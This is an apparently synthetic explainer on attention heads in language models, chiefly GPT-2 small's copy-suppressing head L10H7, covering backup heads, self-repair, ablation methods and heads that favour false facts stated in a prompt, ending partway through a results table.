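# Copy-suppressing and backup attention heads: how they affect which name or fact a language model outputs, and what they do to causal claims

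## How attention heads copy names and how their effects are measured

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A prompt often mentions several people, places or facts that could come next. Which one scores highest depends largely on attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads copy a name from the prompt towards the output, sometimes the wrong one. Heads in later layers may then lower the copied name's score. When a researcher removes the copying heads to measure their effect, other heads sometimes supply the same name, which makes the removed heads look less important than they were.

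In the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence is true but irrelevant to the question, yet it raises the score of "Tokyo" relative to "Beijing". Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested prompts like this for 19 kinds of relation on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. The distraction worked in about three quarters of their test cases. In those cases, it cut the right answer's lead by 3.86 logits on average, which divides the odds between the two answers by about 47. Setting the outputs of 80 heads to zero more than undid the distraction, raising the right answer's lead by nearly one and a half times the amount it had lost.

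The problem matters in practice for models that answer from retrieved passages. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) took questions that six open-weight models could answer unaided and added a true passage about a different entity, year or place. The models switched to the passage's answer in 29.3% of cases, but in 0.9% when the right passage was also included. When the added passage was false, they switched in 75.4% of cases without the right passage and 21.0% with it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new model, reports that irrelevant documents reduced factual scores by 30–40%, and that the drop was 10% after training on such cases. These measurements of answers don't identify which components inside the models are responsible.

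### The residual stream and the two halves of a head

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, which starts out as an embedding of the token and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer holds a set of attention heads and an MLP, a small neural network that works on each position by itself. Heads and MLPs read the vector and add their outputs to it, and that is all they do to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers on this fact. At the end of the stack, the vector is a plain sum:

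r = embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLP layers

The model turns r into logits by comparing it with one fixed vector per vocabulary token, the token's unembedding direction. Apart from a normalisation step (the final LayerNorm), the logit of token t is a dot product, up to a constant:

logit(t) = u_t · r

The logit of "Mary" measures how far the residual stream points in Mary's direction. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, a researcher can split the logit into one contribution per component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines this contribution as the component's direct effect, u_t · C, where C is the component's output. The direct effect excludes any influence the component has on later components.

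A head does two separable jobs. Its QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines where it attends. The head forms a query vector from the current position and a key vector from every position up to that point, multiplies the query with each key, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. Its OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what it writes. It passes the residual stream at each attended position through a fixed matrix and adds up the results according to the weights:

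output = Σ_j A_j · W_OV · x_j

Here A_j is the attention weight on position j, x_j is the residual stream at that position, and W_OV is the fixed matrix.

In a copying head, W_OV turns the vector of an attended token into something close to that token's own unembedding direction, so attending to "Mary" raises the score of "Mary". Such heads are common in at least one toy model with a single layer of attention, where Elhage and colleagues counted 10 copying heads out of 12, using the eigenvalues of the OV circuit as their measure. If the OV circuit had the opposite sign, the same attention would lower the score of "Mary". This is roughly what happens in a negative head such as L10H7 of GPT-2 small (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero), which lowers the scores of tokens that earlier components are already copying. Knowing where a head attends is therefore not enough to tell what it does,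 because two heads can attend equally strongly to the same name and push its score in opposite directions.

The best-known copying heads are induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After the sequence A B … A, they raise the logit of B. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came before it. At the second A, the induction head uses this record to find the position preceded by A and copies the token there, which is B.

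A token's logit can rise because the token appeared earlier in the prompt, even without the repeated prefix that induction needs. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a single random word in front of a question and found that the word's logit rose in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Some of these words started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 and became 10 to 100 times more likely. The researchers call this effect contextual entrainment. It is stronger when the prompt contains a false statement, so it isn't purely mechanical repetition. They linked it to 3–10% of the attention heads, and setting those heads to zero removed most of it.

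Later layers do most of the copying of names from the prompt, at least in the newer model that researchers have studied most closely. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the final position of Qwen3-8B attend to a name only during a window of 8, 10 or 12 of the model's 36 layers. The model never produced the right name when the window was in the first half. Two groups of layers in the second half, one around layer 20 and one near the end, did nearly all the copying. When the researchers stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name, the model often produced a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". Copying evidently doesn't always consist of one head copying one token, but most experiments on suppression and backup treat it that way because they use a task where that description fits fairly well.

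### The indirect object task

The task comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The prompt is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and the right continuation is "Mary". This is indirect object identification, or IOI for short. Four positions have names of their own:

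- IO is the indirect object, "Mary".
- S1 is the first mention of the subject, "John".
- S2 is the second mention of "John".
- END is the last token, "to", where the model makes its prediction.

A model can solve the task by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. A head that copied names indiscriminately would not help, because both names occur in the prompt.

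The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of IO minus the logit of S. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of IO over S, and it ranked IO above S 99.3% of the time. The probability of IO averaged only 49%, since the sentence can also continue with words other than the two names.

The logit difference cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that only detects that a name should come next. It is also close to linear in the residual stream, so the components' contributions add up. Probabilities are less suitable because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

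The logit difference doesn't show whether a component promoted the right name or suppressed the wrong one. A component that copies "Mary" and raises its logit by 1 gets the same score as one that suppresses "John" and lowers its logit by 1. An intervention that damages the model's predictions in general can also look like an improvement, because it flattens the logits and so shrinks the wrong name's lead if it was ahead. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately, and any claim about which name a head promoted or suppressed depends on that check.

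### Removing, patching and freezing

The direct effect excludes what a head does through other components. A head that only changes where a later head attends can have a direct effect near zero and still be essential. To measure the whole effect, researchers ablate the head by overwriting its output, then let the rest of the model run as usual and compare the logits with those from the unmodified run.

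The measured effect of ablating a head depends on what replaces its output. Zero ablation uses zeros, which can disrupt later components if they rely on the head's average output as a constant background. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of prompts, so it removes only what varies across the set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which is half of what the model needs to solve the task. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another input. The head really produces this output, but it carries content from an unrelated prompt.

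Activation patching is the more controlled version of the same idea. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", runs the model on one and saves its internal values. The researcher then runs the model on the other prompt, replaces one component's value with the saved one, and measures how far the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" move. They move only if the component responds to the difference between the prompts. A component that signals "the answer is a city" has the same output in both runs, so patching it changes nothing.

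The result of a patch also depends on its direction. Noising puts values from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, which tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising puts values from the original prompt into a run on the altered one, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give opposite results for backup heads. Suppose either of two heads can supply "Mary" by itself. Denoising either head brings "Mary" back, but noising just one changes nothing because the other still supplies the name. Someone who only noised heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

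Freezing means holding later components at their values from the original run while changing an earlier one, which cuts off the earlier component's indirect effects through them. To measure a head's direct effect on the output, Wang and colleagues replaced that head's output with its output on a sentence with other names, froze all other heads, and let the MLPs and normalisation recompute. Their "direct" effect therefore includes whatever passes through the MLPs. Rushing and Nanda's dot product leaves this out, so the two measures are not quite comparable. Researchers can also freeze only a head's attention weights. The head then reads from the same positions regardless of upstream changes, so any remaining change in its output must come from the information at those positions.

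### Self-repair

If nothing later in the model depended on a head, ablating it would change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. Usually the logit changes by less. Rushing and Nanda define the gap as self-repair:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. In the paper's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. After a resample ablation its direct effect is usually close to zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model restored 0.3 of the 0.5 lost.

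Self-repair can be negative for two reasons. If the head was lowering the token's logit, ablating it raises the logit, and ordinary self-repair is negative because later components push the logit back down. If the head was raising the logit, a negative value means that the ablation made later components perform worse, so the logit fell by more than the head's own contribution. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage.

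The name suggests that the model notices a fault and mends it. The formula is only a subtraction, and it gives a positive number whenever something later happens to offset the loss. The final LayerNorm shows how little it takes. Before the model computes its logits, this step divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the vector's length. A head that strongly favours the correct token usually points partly the same way as the rest of the sum, so removing its output tends to shorten the vector. The scale drops to a smaller value S′, and every remaining contribution grows. With no other component reacting, the change in the logit is

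Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. When the head is ablated, rescaling adds 0.2 to the existing logit, and losing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The difference of 0.19 counts as self-repair, even though no other head or MLP has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda isolate this part by freezing everything after the ablated head except the normalisation, and they roughly estimate that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so, ignoring constant terms, it can widen the gap between two names but can't change which has the higher logit.

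### Steering, suppression and replacement

A model can give "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in several ways, which are easy to confuse because the final logit difference may be the same.

One way to lower the logit of "John" is to steer the copying head's attention away from that name. An earlier head writes something into the residual stream at END that changes the copying head's query, so the copying head attends to "Mary" instead. This steering works through the copying head's QK circuit, and Wang and colleagues call the heads that do it S-inhibition heads. The word "inhibition" can mislead, because these heads act on attention and lower the logit of "John" only as a result.

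A suppressing head acts after earlier components have already copied a word. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the words "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love", which is already in the text. The residual stream at the current position then points towards "love", which causes the suppressing head to attend back to that word and lower its score, so "war" can become the top prediction. The copying head's attention and output don't change, and the suppressing head has a negative direct effect on the copied token. Freezing the copying head's attention weights can help distinguish suppression from steering. With those weights frozen, ablating a steering head should make little difference, but ablating a suppressing head should still raise the copied token's score.

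A backup head contributes little in the intact model. When the copying head is ablated, the backup head takes over by attending to "Mary" and raising that name's logit. An experimenter who never ablated anything would have no reason to single out the backup head.

Suppression and replacement are hard to tell apart under ablation. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and a later head, triggered by that copy, subtracts 1, for a net contribution of 2. Removing the copying head leaves the later head with nothing to suppress, so its −1 disappears. The logit falls by 2 although the lost direct effect was 3, so self-repair is 1, even though no other head has started copying "Mary". Now suppose instead that there is no suppressing head, but a backup head starts adding 1 after the removal. The logit again falls by 2 and self-repair is again 1. Because the totals match, distinguishing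 the two cases requires measuring the later heads individually before and after the ablation, to see whether a head went from −1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.

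## GPT-2 small's head L10H7, which lowers tokens already being copied

L10H7 in GPT-2 small is the most thoroughly studied suppressing head. Wang and colleagues found it in the IOI task, where it lowers the logit of "Mary", the right answer, and classed it as a negative name mover head. McDougall and colleagues studied it on ordinary web text and described it more simply as lowering the logit of whichever token the earlier layers are already copying from the context. The head looks like a defect if judged on the IOI task alone, because the token being copied there happens to be the right answer.

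McDougall and colleagues divide the "All's fair in love and war" example into three steps: earlier components copy "love", L10H7 attends back to that word, and the head lowers the logit for "love".

GPT-2 small completes the phrase as "All's fair in love and love" without L10H7 and as "All's fair in love and war" with it. None of the three steps raises the logit of "war". The head lowers the logit of one candidate, and the rest of the model determines which other candidate ranks highest.

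### What the head does on web text

The same thing happens with names. One text in the data begins "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess". Earlier layers copy "Adobe", L10H7 lowers it, and the real next word is "passwords". Another text mentions a tourist area in Beijing and later continues "A university in". The copied candidate is "Beijing", but the real next word is "Northeastern". Both copied words are plausible, and many sentences do continue "A university in Beijing". Lowering them helps here because the real next word is different.

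On other texts, L10H7 makes the model's predictions worse. Researchers score a language model by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. L10H7's direct effect raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it. Most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small, not only suppressing heads, have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. L10H7 helps only on average, and the average benefit is small. When McDougall and colleagues ablated its direct path to the logits, the mean loss rose by 0.0102, from about 3.03. Ablating its paths through later components raised the loss by only 0.0016, so the direct effect accounts for most of the head's benefit.

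To find out how often the three steps describe what the head is doing, the researchers mean-ablated it on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. They then sampled from the 5% of tokens where its effect was greatest, which account for half of its total benefit. For each sampled token they checked three conditions:

- Just before L10H7, the model's ten strongest predictions included a token from the context.
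- That token was one of the two that L10H7 attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

To check the first condition, the researchers read the model's prediction partway through using the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the unfinished residual stream as if the model ended there. All three conditions held in 80% of the sample. This is good evidence about the cases where the head is most useful, but it covers only those cases, and there is no comparison rate for ordinary tokens or other heads.

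### What the weights show

A head's behaviour on text depends on the rest of the model, but its weights can be studied in isolation. For L10H7, doing so gives a fairly clear result.

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would add to every logit if it attended to a single token and the attended position held no information about anything else:

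W_U · W_OV · E

Here W_U holds the unembedding directions and W_OV is the head's output-value matrix. E holds an "effective embedding" for each token, which is what the first MLP layer produces from that token alone. GPT-2 small seems to use this vector more than the raw embedding. Deleting the raw embedding from the residual stream after the first MLP layer slightly lowered the average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

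The product is a table with one row and one column per token. Each column lists what the head adds to every logit when it attends to that column's token, and the diagonal entry is the effect on the token's own logit. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten that the head lowers most. For 98.86%, it is among the 5% lowered most, or about 2,500 tokens. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that", "their" and "the".

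In real text, a position holds information about more than one token, so the researchers also tested the result on OpenWebText. They took all pairs of positions where L10H7 gave at least 10% of its attention from one to the other. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten tokens that the head lowered most.

In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was another form of the same word. For example, the head attends to "prisons" and lowers "prison", or attends to "keley" (a fragment of "Berkeley") and lowers the whole name. This is partly because related tokens have similar vectors, but the average cosine similarity in these cases was only 0.52, and the researchers think that the head suppresses a word together with its variants. This matters for names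 because a tokenizer often represents the same name differently depending on whether a space comes before it.

As for the QK circuit, if copy suppression is right, attention should go to the token that the model is predicting. The researchers imitated a model that predicts one token and nothing else by using that token's unembedding vector as the query. The keys were the effective embeddings:

W_U · W_QK · E

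Each row of this second table shows how strongly a position predicting a given token would attend to each token in the vocabulary. In 95.72% of rows, the highest entry is for the predicted token itself.

That figure would mean little without a control, because GPT-2 small has tied embeddings: it uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. A vector that represents "the next token is love" therefore resembles one that represents "the current token is love". A head that only attended to earlier copies of the current token might pass the test without responding to predictions.

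McDougall and colleagues therefore ran the calculation again using effective embeddings, which represent the current token, as queries. If L10H7 merely matched similar vectors, each token's own key should have ranked at least as high as before, but its median rank fell from first to around 80th. L3H0, a head that attends to duplicates of the current token, shows the reverse pattern, with a median rank of 2 when the query represents the current token and about 1,900 when it represents a predicted one. The comparison makes it hard to explain L10H7's score by tied embeddings alone.

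### Stripping the head down to copy suppression

The weights show that L10H7 can suppress copied tokens, but it could also do other things. To measure how much of its effect is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else it does and measured how far the model's predictions changed. They call this copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA).

At each position where the model makes a prediction, the procedure runs as follows:

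1. Split L10H7's output into one term for each attended position, weighted by the head's real attention.
2. Use the logit lens to rank the context tokens by how strongly the model predicts them just before L10H7.
3. Keep the terms that come from the top 5% of these tokens, and replace the rest with their averages. This is the QK part of the ablation.
4. Project each remaining term onto the unembedding direction of the token it came from, and discard the rest of the vector. Discard the projection too if it would raise the token's logit. This is the OV part.

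At the word "and" in "All's fair in love and", the head can then do one thing only, which is to lower "love".

The researchers compared the model's predictions before and after with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions:

D(π‖π′) = Σ_t π(t) · log(π(t) / π′(t))

Here π(t) is the intact model's probability for token t, and π′(t) is its probability after the ablation. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. The score then sets the damage from CSPA against the damage from removing the head's direct effect altogether by mean ablation:

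effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

Both divergences are averages over OpenWebText. If the stripped-down head gave the same predictions as the original, D_CSPA would be zero and the score would be 100%. If it did no better than mean ablation, the two divergences would be equal and the score would be zero. For example, if the average divergence were 0.100 under mean ablation and 0.023 under CSPA, the stripped-down head would preserve 77% of the original head's effect.

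The real score was 76.9%. It was 95.2% with only the QK part of the ablation and 81.1% with only the OV part. Ignoring tokens that the model isn't predicting therefore lowers the score only a little, and most of the missing quarter comes from step 4, which reduces the head's output to one direction per attended token. Suppression of related word forms would have this effect, since the projection keeps only the head's effect along the attended token's own direction.

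The 76.9% is a share of an average divergence, not a frequency, so tokens where the head has a large effect count for much more than the many tokens where it has almost none. When the researchers sorted the tokens into a hundred groups by the size of the head's effect, CSPA preserved 88.1% in the group with the largest effects.

The figure also isn't a share of the head's usefulness. McDougall and colleagues applied the same formula to the loss and got 82% for the net change. When they ignored the sign of each change, so that improvements on some tokens could no longer cancel harm on others, the result fell to 45%. Copy suppression explains the head's average benefit much better than its effect on the loss for individual tokens.

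Part of the gap comes from rare tokens. If the true next token has a probability of 0.0002 and the head halves it, the loss on that token rises by 0.69, while the KL divergence barely moves. CSPA deletes such effects because it keeps only tokens that the model strongly predicts.

The 76.9% should also be compared with other heads' scores rather than with zero. The researchers ran CSPA on every head in the last three layers, and many scored above 50%, including some that are clearly not suppressors. L10H7 scored highest, and that ranking is better evidence than the percentage alone, because almost any late head apparently gets a good part of the score.

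Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) identified the same head by a different method in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. In layer 10 of GPT-2 small, the researchers found features that respond to an earlier occurrence of a token and strongly lower that token's logit. L10H7 contributed more to these features than any other head. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original study.

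Their survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small suggests that L10H7 is unusual in having one main role. From ten features per head, they estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two unrelated jobs. They also found that replacing the outputs of late layers with the autoencoders' reconstructions increased the logit difference in the IOI task. They suspected that the reconstructions had lost the negative heads' features, but they didn't test this.

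### Related heads in GPT-2 small and elsewhere

GPT-2 small has a second copy-suppressing head, L11H10, one layer later. Once L10H7 has lowered "love", the residual stream predicts "love" less strongly, so L11H10 suppresses it less. If a researcher ablates L10H7, the prediction stays strong and L11H10 suppresses it more than usual.

McDougall and colleagues measured this by cutting L10H7's influence on later components while leaving its direct effect on the logits in place. L11H10 then suppresses the token as if L10H7 had not already done so. This double suppression causes the loss increase of 0.0016. When the researchers let L11H10 keep receiving L10H7's output, the increase was only 0.0008, so about half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss runs through L11H10. Oddly, the KL divergence hardly differed between the two conditions.

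Ablating L10H7 alone understates how much it suppresses, because L11H10 makes up for some of the lost suppression. Both heads also offset the removal of copying heads in the IOI task, where they account for 39% of the self-repair.

Copy suppression may also explain what McDougall and colleagues call anti-induction heads, which researchers had noticed earlier while cataloguing induction heads. These heads find a repeated pattern as induction heads do, but make the token that came next the first time less likely. After "Barack Obama … Barack", such a head attends to "Obama" and lowers its probability. If copy suppression is right, anti-induction heads don't need their own mechanism for finding patterns, because an ordinary induction head predicts "Obama" and the suppressing head responds to that prediction.

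The researchers tested this by scoring each head on how much it lowered the repeated token in sequences of random tokens, and on how much it lowered the indirect object's name in the IOI task. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated across GPT-2, Pythia and other model families. In the first version of McDougall and colleagues' paper, L10H7 scored highest on both.

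Random tokens have no grammar or indirect objects, so a head that behaves the same way on both tasks probably isn't using anything specific to either. One weakness of the correlation is that it leaves out heads that suppress on one task and copy on the other. In a second comparison, which used suppression on OpenWebText instead of the IOI task, no heads had clearly opposite signs. Some heads suppressed in one setting and did nothing in the other, so one mechanism may not explain every case.

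There is less evidence from other models. McDougall and colleagues ran the QK test on every head of GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out were among the three that most strongly lowered the right name in the IOI task. This overlap between a test of attention and a test of output would be unlikely by chance. Nobody repeated the full analysis on GPT-2 Medium, so it has no figure corresponding to the 76.9%.

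Pythia, a family of open models, has heads that suppress in the same way but more weakly, in models as large as six billion parameters. The Pythia models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices and were trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and might encourage it to build in redundancy. Copy suppression therefore evidently doesn't require dropout or a shared embedding and unembedding matrix. Llama-2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, also has suppressing heads, but each has a much smaller effect on the logits, perhaps because larger models spread suppression over more heads. The published version also reports that Llama-2's heads don't divide into positive and negative ones on the IOI task, so the findings from GPT-2 small may not apply even to other models that have suppressing heads.

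### Confidence, and why such heads form

A head that lowers the model's most likely token should make its predictions less concentrated. Entropy measures how spread out the probability is, and is zero when all of it is on one token. McDougall and colleagues calculated the entropy of the final prediction with and without each head's direct contribution. Most heads lower the entropy, but L10H7 raises it most conspicuously, and L11H10 and L8H10 raise it to a lesser degree.

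This follows almost automatically from suppression and doesn't show that the change helps the model. Calibration is a more informative test. When a well-calibrated model gives tokens a probability of 70%, they are right 70% of the time. An overconfident model is right less often. The researchers plotted the model's accuracy against its stated probabilities and measured how closely its deviation from perfect calibration resembled that of a model that is always certain. A score of one means complete overconfidence, and zero means perfect calibration. Most heads raise the score, and L10H7 lowers it more than any other head.

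McDougall and colleagues also write that removing L10H7 turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. This is probably a slip, since removing a head that reduces overconfidence should have the opposite effect.

Training could produce such heads because they improve calibration, or the improved calibration could be a side effect. The researchers offer three theories, which they call speculative.

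L10H7 may have formed because it limits overconfidence. Extra confidence lowers the loss only slightly when the model is right but raises it a lot when the model is wrong. Suppose the model raises its probability for "love" from 98% to 99%. If "love" is right, the loss falls by about 0.01. If it is wrong, the probability left for all other tokens has halved, and the loss rises by about 0.69. A head that holds back the leading candidate would prevent such losses. The calibration results fit this theory, but they would look the same if the head had formed for another reason. One test would be to find the tokens where the head helps most when it first appears in training, and check whether the wrong candidates there had very high probabilities, as the theory predicts. It isn't obvious that they would in examples like "A university in Beijing".

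**Naive copying.** Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text. Early in training, a model can exploit this by copying words from the context indiscriminately, which can produce errors like "All's fair in love and love". A later head could then form to correct the excess. On this theory, suppressing heads should appear as copying develops or soon after, and *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) finds that copying appears first. This order is only mild support, since a head can't usefully suppress copies until something produces them, regardless of why it forms.

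Tied embeddings might make copy-suppressing heads stronger, but they can't be the only cause. When a model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, the current token's vector already points towards that same token as the next prediction. Without some correction, the model would tend to repeat every word, and a suppressing head could cancel this tendency. The strongest examples are in GPT-2 small and a set of GPT-2 replications from Stanford, all with tied embeddings. However, Pythia has suppressing heads too, even though its embeddings aren't tied. The theory that the head develops to cancel repetition also predicts that it mostly attends to the current token early in training, but the researchers didn't test this.

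All three theories predict that L10H7 will fail to suppress function words, so these exceptions don't help to choose between them. Words like "of" have short unembedding vectors in GPT-2 small, so the model is less likely to predict them with great confidence, and tied embeddings are less likely to make it repeat them. One "of" is also little evidence that another will follow, so there is no reason to copy it.

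The question may have more than one answer, because a head can form for one reason and later become useful for another. McDougall and colleagues suggest, for example, that suppression of related word forms could have developed later.

### What the account leaves out

The query is the weakest part of the account. The weight analysis used a single token's unembedding vector as the query, but a real query comes from a residual stream that contains much more. CSPA selects which attended tokens to keep but leaves L10H7's real attention weights in place, so it can't show why the head attended to those tokens.

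The researchers tested the idealised version by recalculating the head's attention to each context token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding direction. This preserved only 25% of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence as before, so the head's attention depends on more than the predicted token. The simplified head mostly failed on proper nouns and similar words. The real head attends most to a capitalised word nine times as often as the simplified one does.

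They then also let the calculation use the directions of related word forms, and fitted a separate scale and offset for each token in the vocabulary. This raised the figure to 61%, though much of the improvement may come from the fitting. In 57 of 6,000 test cases, the predictions still differed substantially from the original model's, and in 39 of those the head was attending most to a capitalised word. The copy-suppression explanation is therefore least reliable for names, which limits its use in explaining how a model chooses between people or places.

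The same gap appears in the IOI task. L10H7 attends to "Mary" more than to "John" mainly because of what two name mover heads, L9H6 and L9H9, have written into the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues split each head's output into a part along the unembedding direction of "Mary", which raises that token's logit, and a perpendicular part. For both heads, the perpendicular part contributed slightly more to L10H7's preference, so less than half of the signal that triggers the suppression comes from the raised logit for "Mary".

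Nobody knows what the rest represents. On web text, the head depends on it most in the same cases where it depends most on the predicted token, so the two appear to serve related functions. That makes it more likely that the copying heads send a second signal along with the prediction, perhaps one that marks the word as a name or as a copy.

The account of the keys is also idealised, though less so. When the researchers reduced the keys of strongly attended tokens to their effective embeddings, the median attention on them fell by 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The drop shrank to 0.06 when they instead let each position process its own token through all the earlier layers, without information from the other words.

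McDougall and colleagues' account predicts which token L10H7 will lower if the model is already copying one, but they say they can't explain when the head acts or how strongly. The model's top prediction depends on that strength. In "All's fair in love and", the head lowers "love" enough for "war" to overtake it. In the IOI task, the head also lowers "Mary", but "Mary" remains the top prediction.

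## False statements in the prompt: suppression that does not depend on truth

The prompt "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is" contains only the wrong answer, whereas prompts in the IOI task contain both candidate names. The model has to recall the right answer, "English", from training. A head that makes "Indonesian" less likely helps the model answer correctly. The head might do this because the statement is false, or only because the model is copying "Indonesian". Experiments on GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B mostly support the copying explanation, so the same heads can also push a model away from a true answer.

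### Remembered and stated capitals

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. They made 62,992 prompts by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals. Pythia-1.4B gave the memorized capital ("Warsaw") in 43% of cases and the one stated in the prompt ("London") in 26%. Larger models gave the memorized capital more often, and all models did so more often for countries that were common in the training text.

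The researchers then compared each head's direct effects on the two cities and picked out heads that consistently favoured one. L15H7 favoured the remembered capital. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, which reverses its effect rather than just removing it, the model gave the stated city in 86.2% of cases and the remembered one in 4%. Strengthening the head had a much smaller effect, raising the remembered capital's share only from 43% to 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in the newer Gemma2-2B, where making the model copy took a weaker intervention than making it recall.

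L15H7 probably isn't a suppressing head, because its weights mostly write geographical words, which suggests that it supplies places. Yu and colleagues ranked heads by logit difference, which can't distinguish promotion from suppression. The head also seems to be specialised. On CounterFact, a collection of factual sentences on many subjects, the same scaling made both the remembered and the stated answers less common, and the model more often gave neither.

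The balance between memory and prompt also depends heavily on wording. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models, without the head interventions. Larger models again tended to give the remembered answer more often, but only 17 models clearly showed the advantage of common countries. Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0% of the time with the original question and 95% of the time when the prompt instead ended with words like "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A head's apparent effect on which answer the model gives could easily depend on wording too.

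### Strengthening the suppressing heads

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, built the "Redefine" prompts from CounterFact, with separate sets of 10,000 for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%.

In GPT-2 small, the heads that most favoured the false answer included L9H6 and L9H9, which also copy "Mary" in the IOI task. The two that most opposed it were L10H7 and L11H10, the copy-suppressing heads that McDougall and colleagues studied. Both attended mainly to the false word and lowered its logit by 1.13 and 1.05 on average. They contributed less to the true answer's logit than the average head in their layers did. Ortu and colleagues looked at the two logits separately, so their results show that these heads lower the false answer's logit and don't supply the true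 answer.

To strengthen the suppression, the researchers multiplied a single attention weight in each head:

A(END, false word) ← α · A(END, false word)

END is again the last token, and the false word is "Indonesian" in the first sentence. The head has already computed its attention weights at this point, so the others stay as they were. The change adds the following to the head's output, where A is the original weight and x is the residual stream at the false word:

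(α − 1) · A · W_OV · x

Setting α to 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes everything the head reads from the false word. With α at 5, L10H7 would lower the logit for "Indonesian" by about 5.7 instead of 1.13, assuming that nearly all of the head's effect comes from that position and ignoring the final normalisation.

With α at 5, the true answer beat the false one in about half of the prompts in both models, up from 4% in GPT-2 small and 30% in Pythia-6.9B. The intervention changed only two attention weights in GPT-2 small and three in Pythia-6.9B (in heads L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8).

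The intervention doesn't show that the heads can recognise a falsehood. The researchers knew which word was false and increased the heads' attention to that word only. A head that suppresses any word it attends to would produce the same improvement.

### The reproduction

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with more values of α. They describe the scaled weight as linking the false token to the true one, which is confusing because the true answer is often not in the prompt. They say they follow Ortu and colleagues' method, in which the link runs from the last token to the false token.

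They also varied the grammar. The original prompts repeat a plain sentence, such as "iPhone was developed by Google". The variants begin "Consider iPhone. It was developed by" or "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by". For five of the nine combinations, the table shows how many of GPT-2 small's 10,000 answers were true.

| First sentence | Second sentence | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
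|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 6 | 45 | 267 | 2,896 | 4,481 | 61 |
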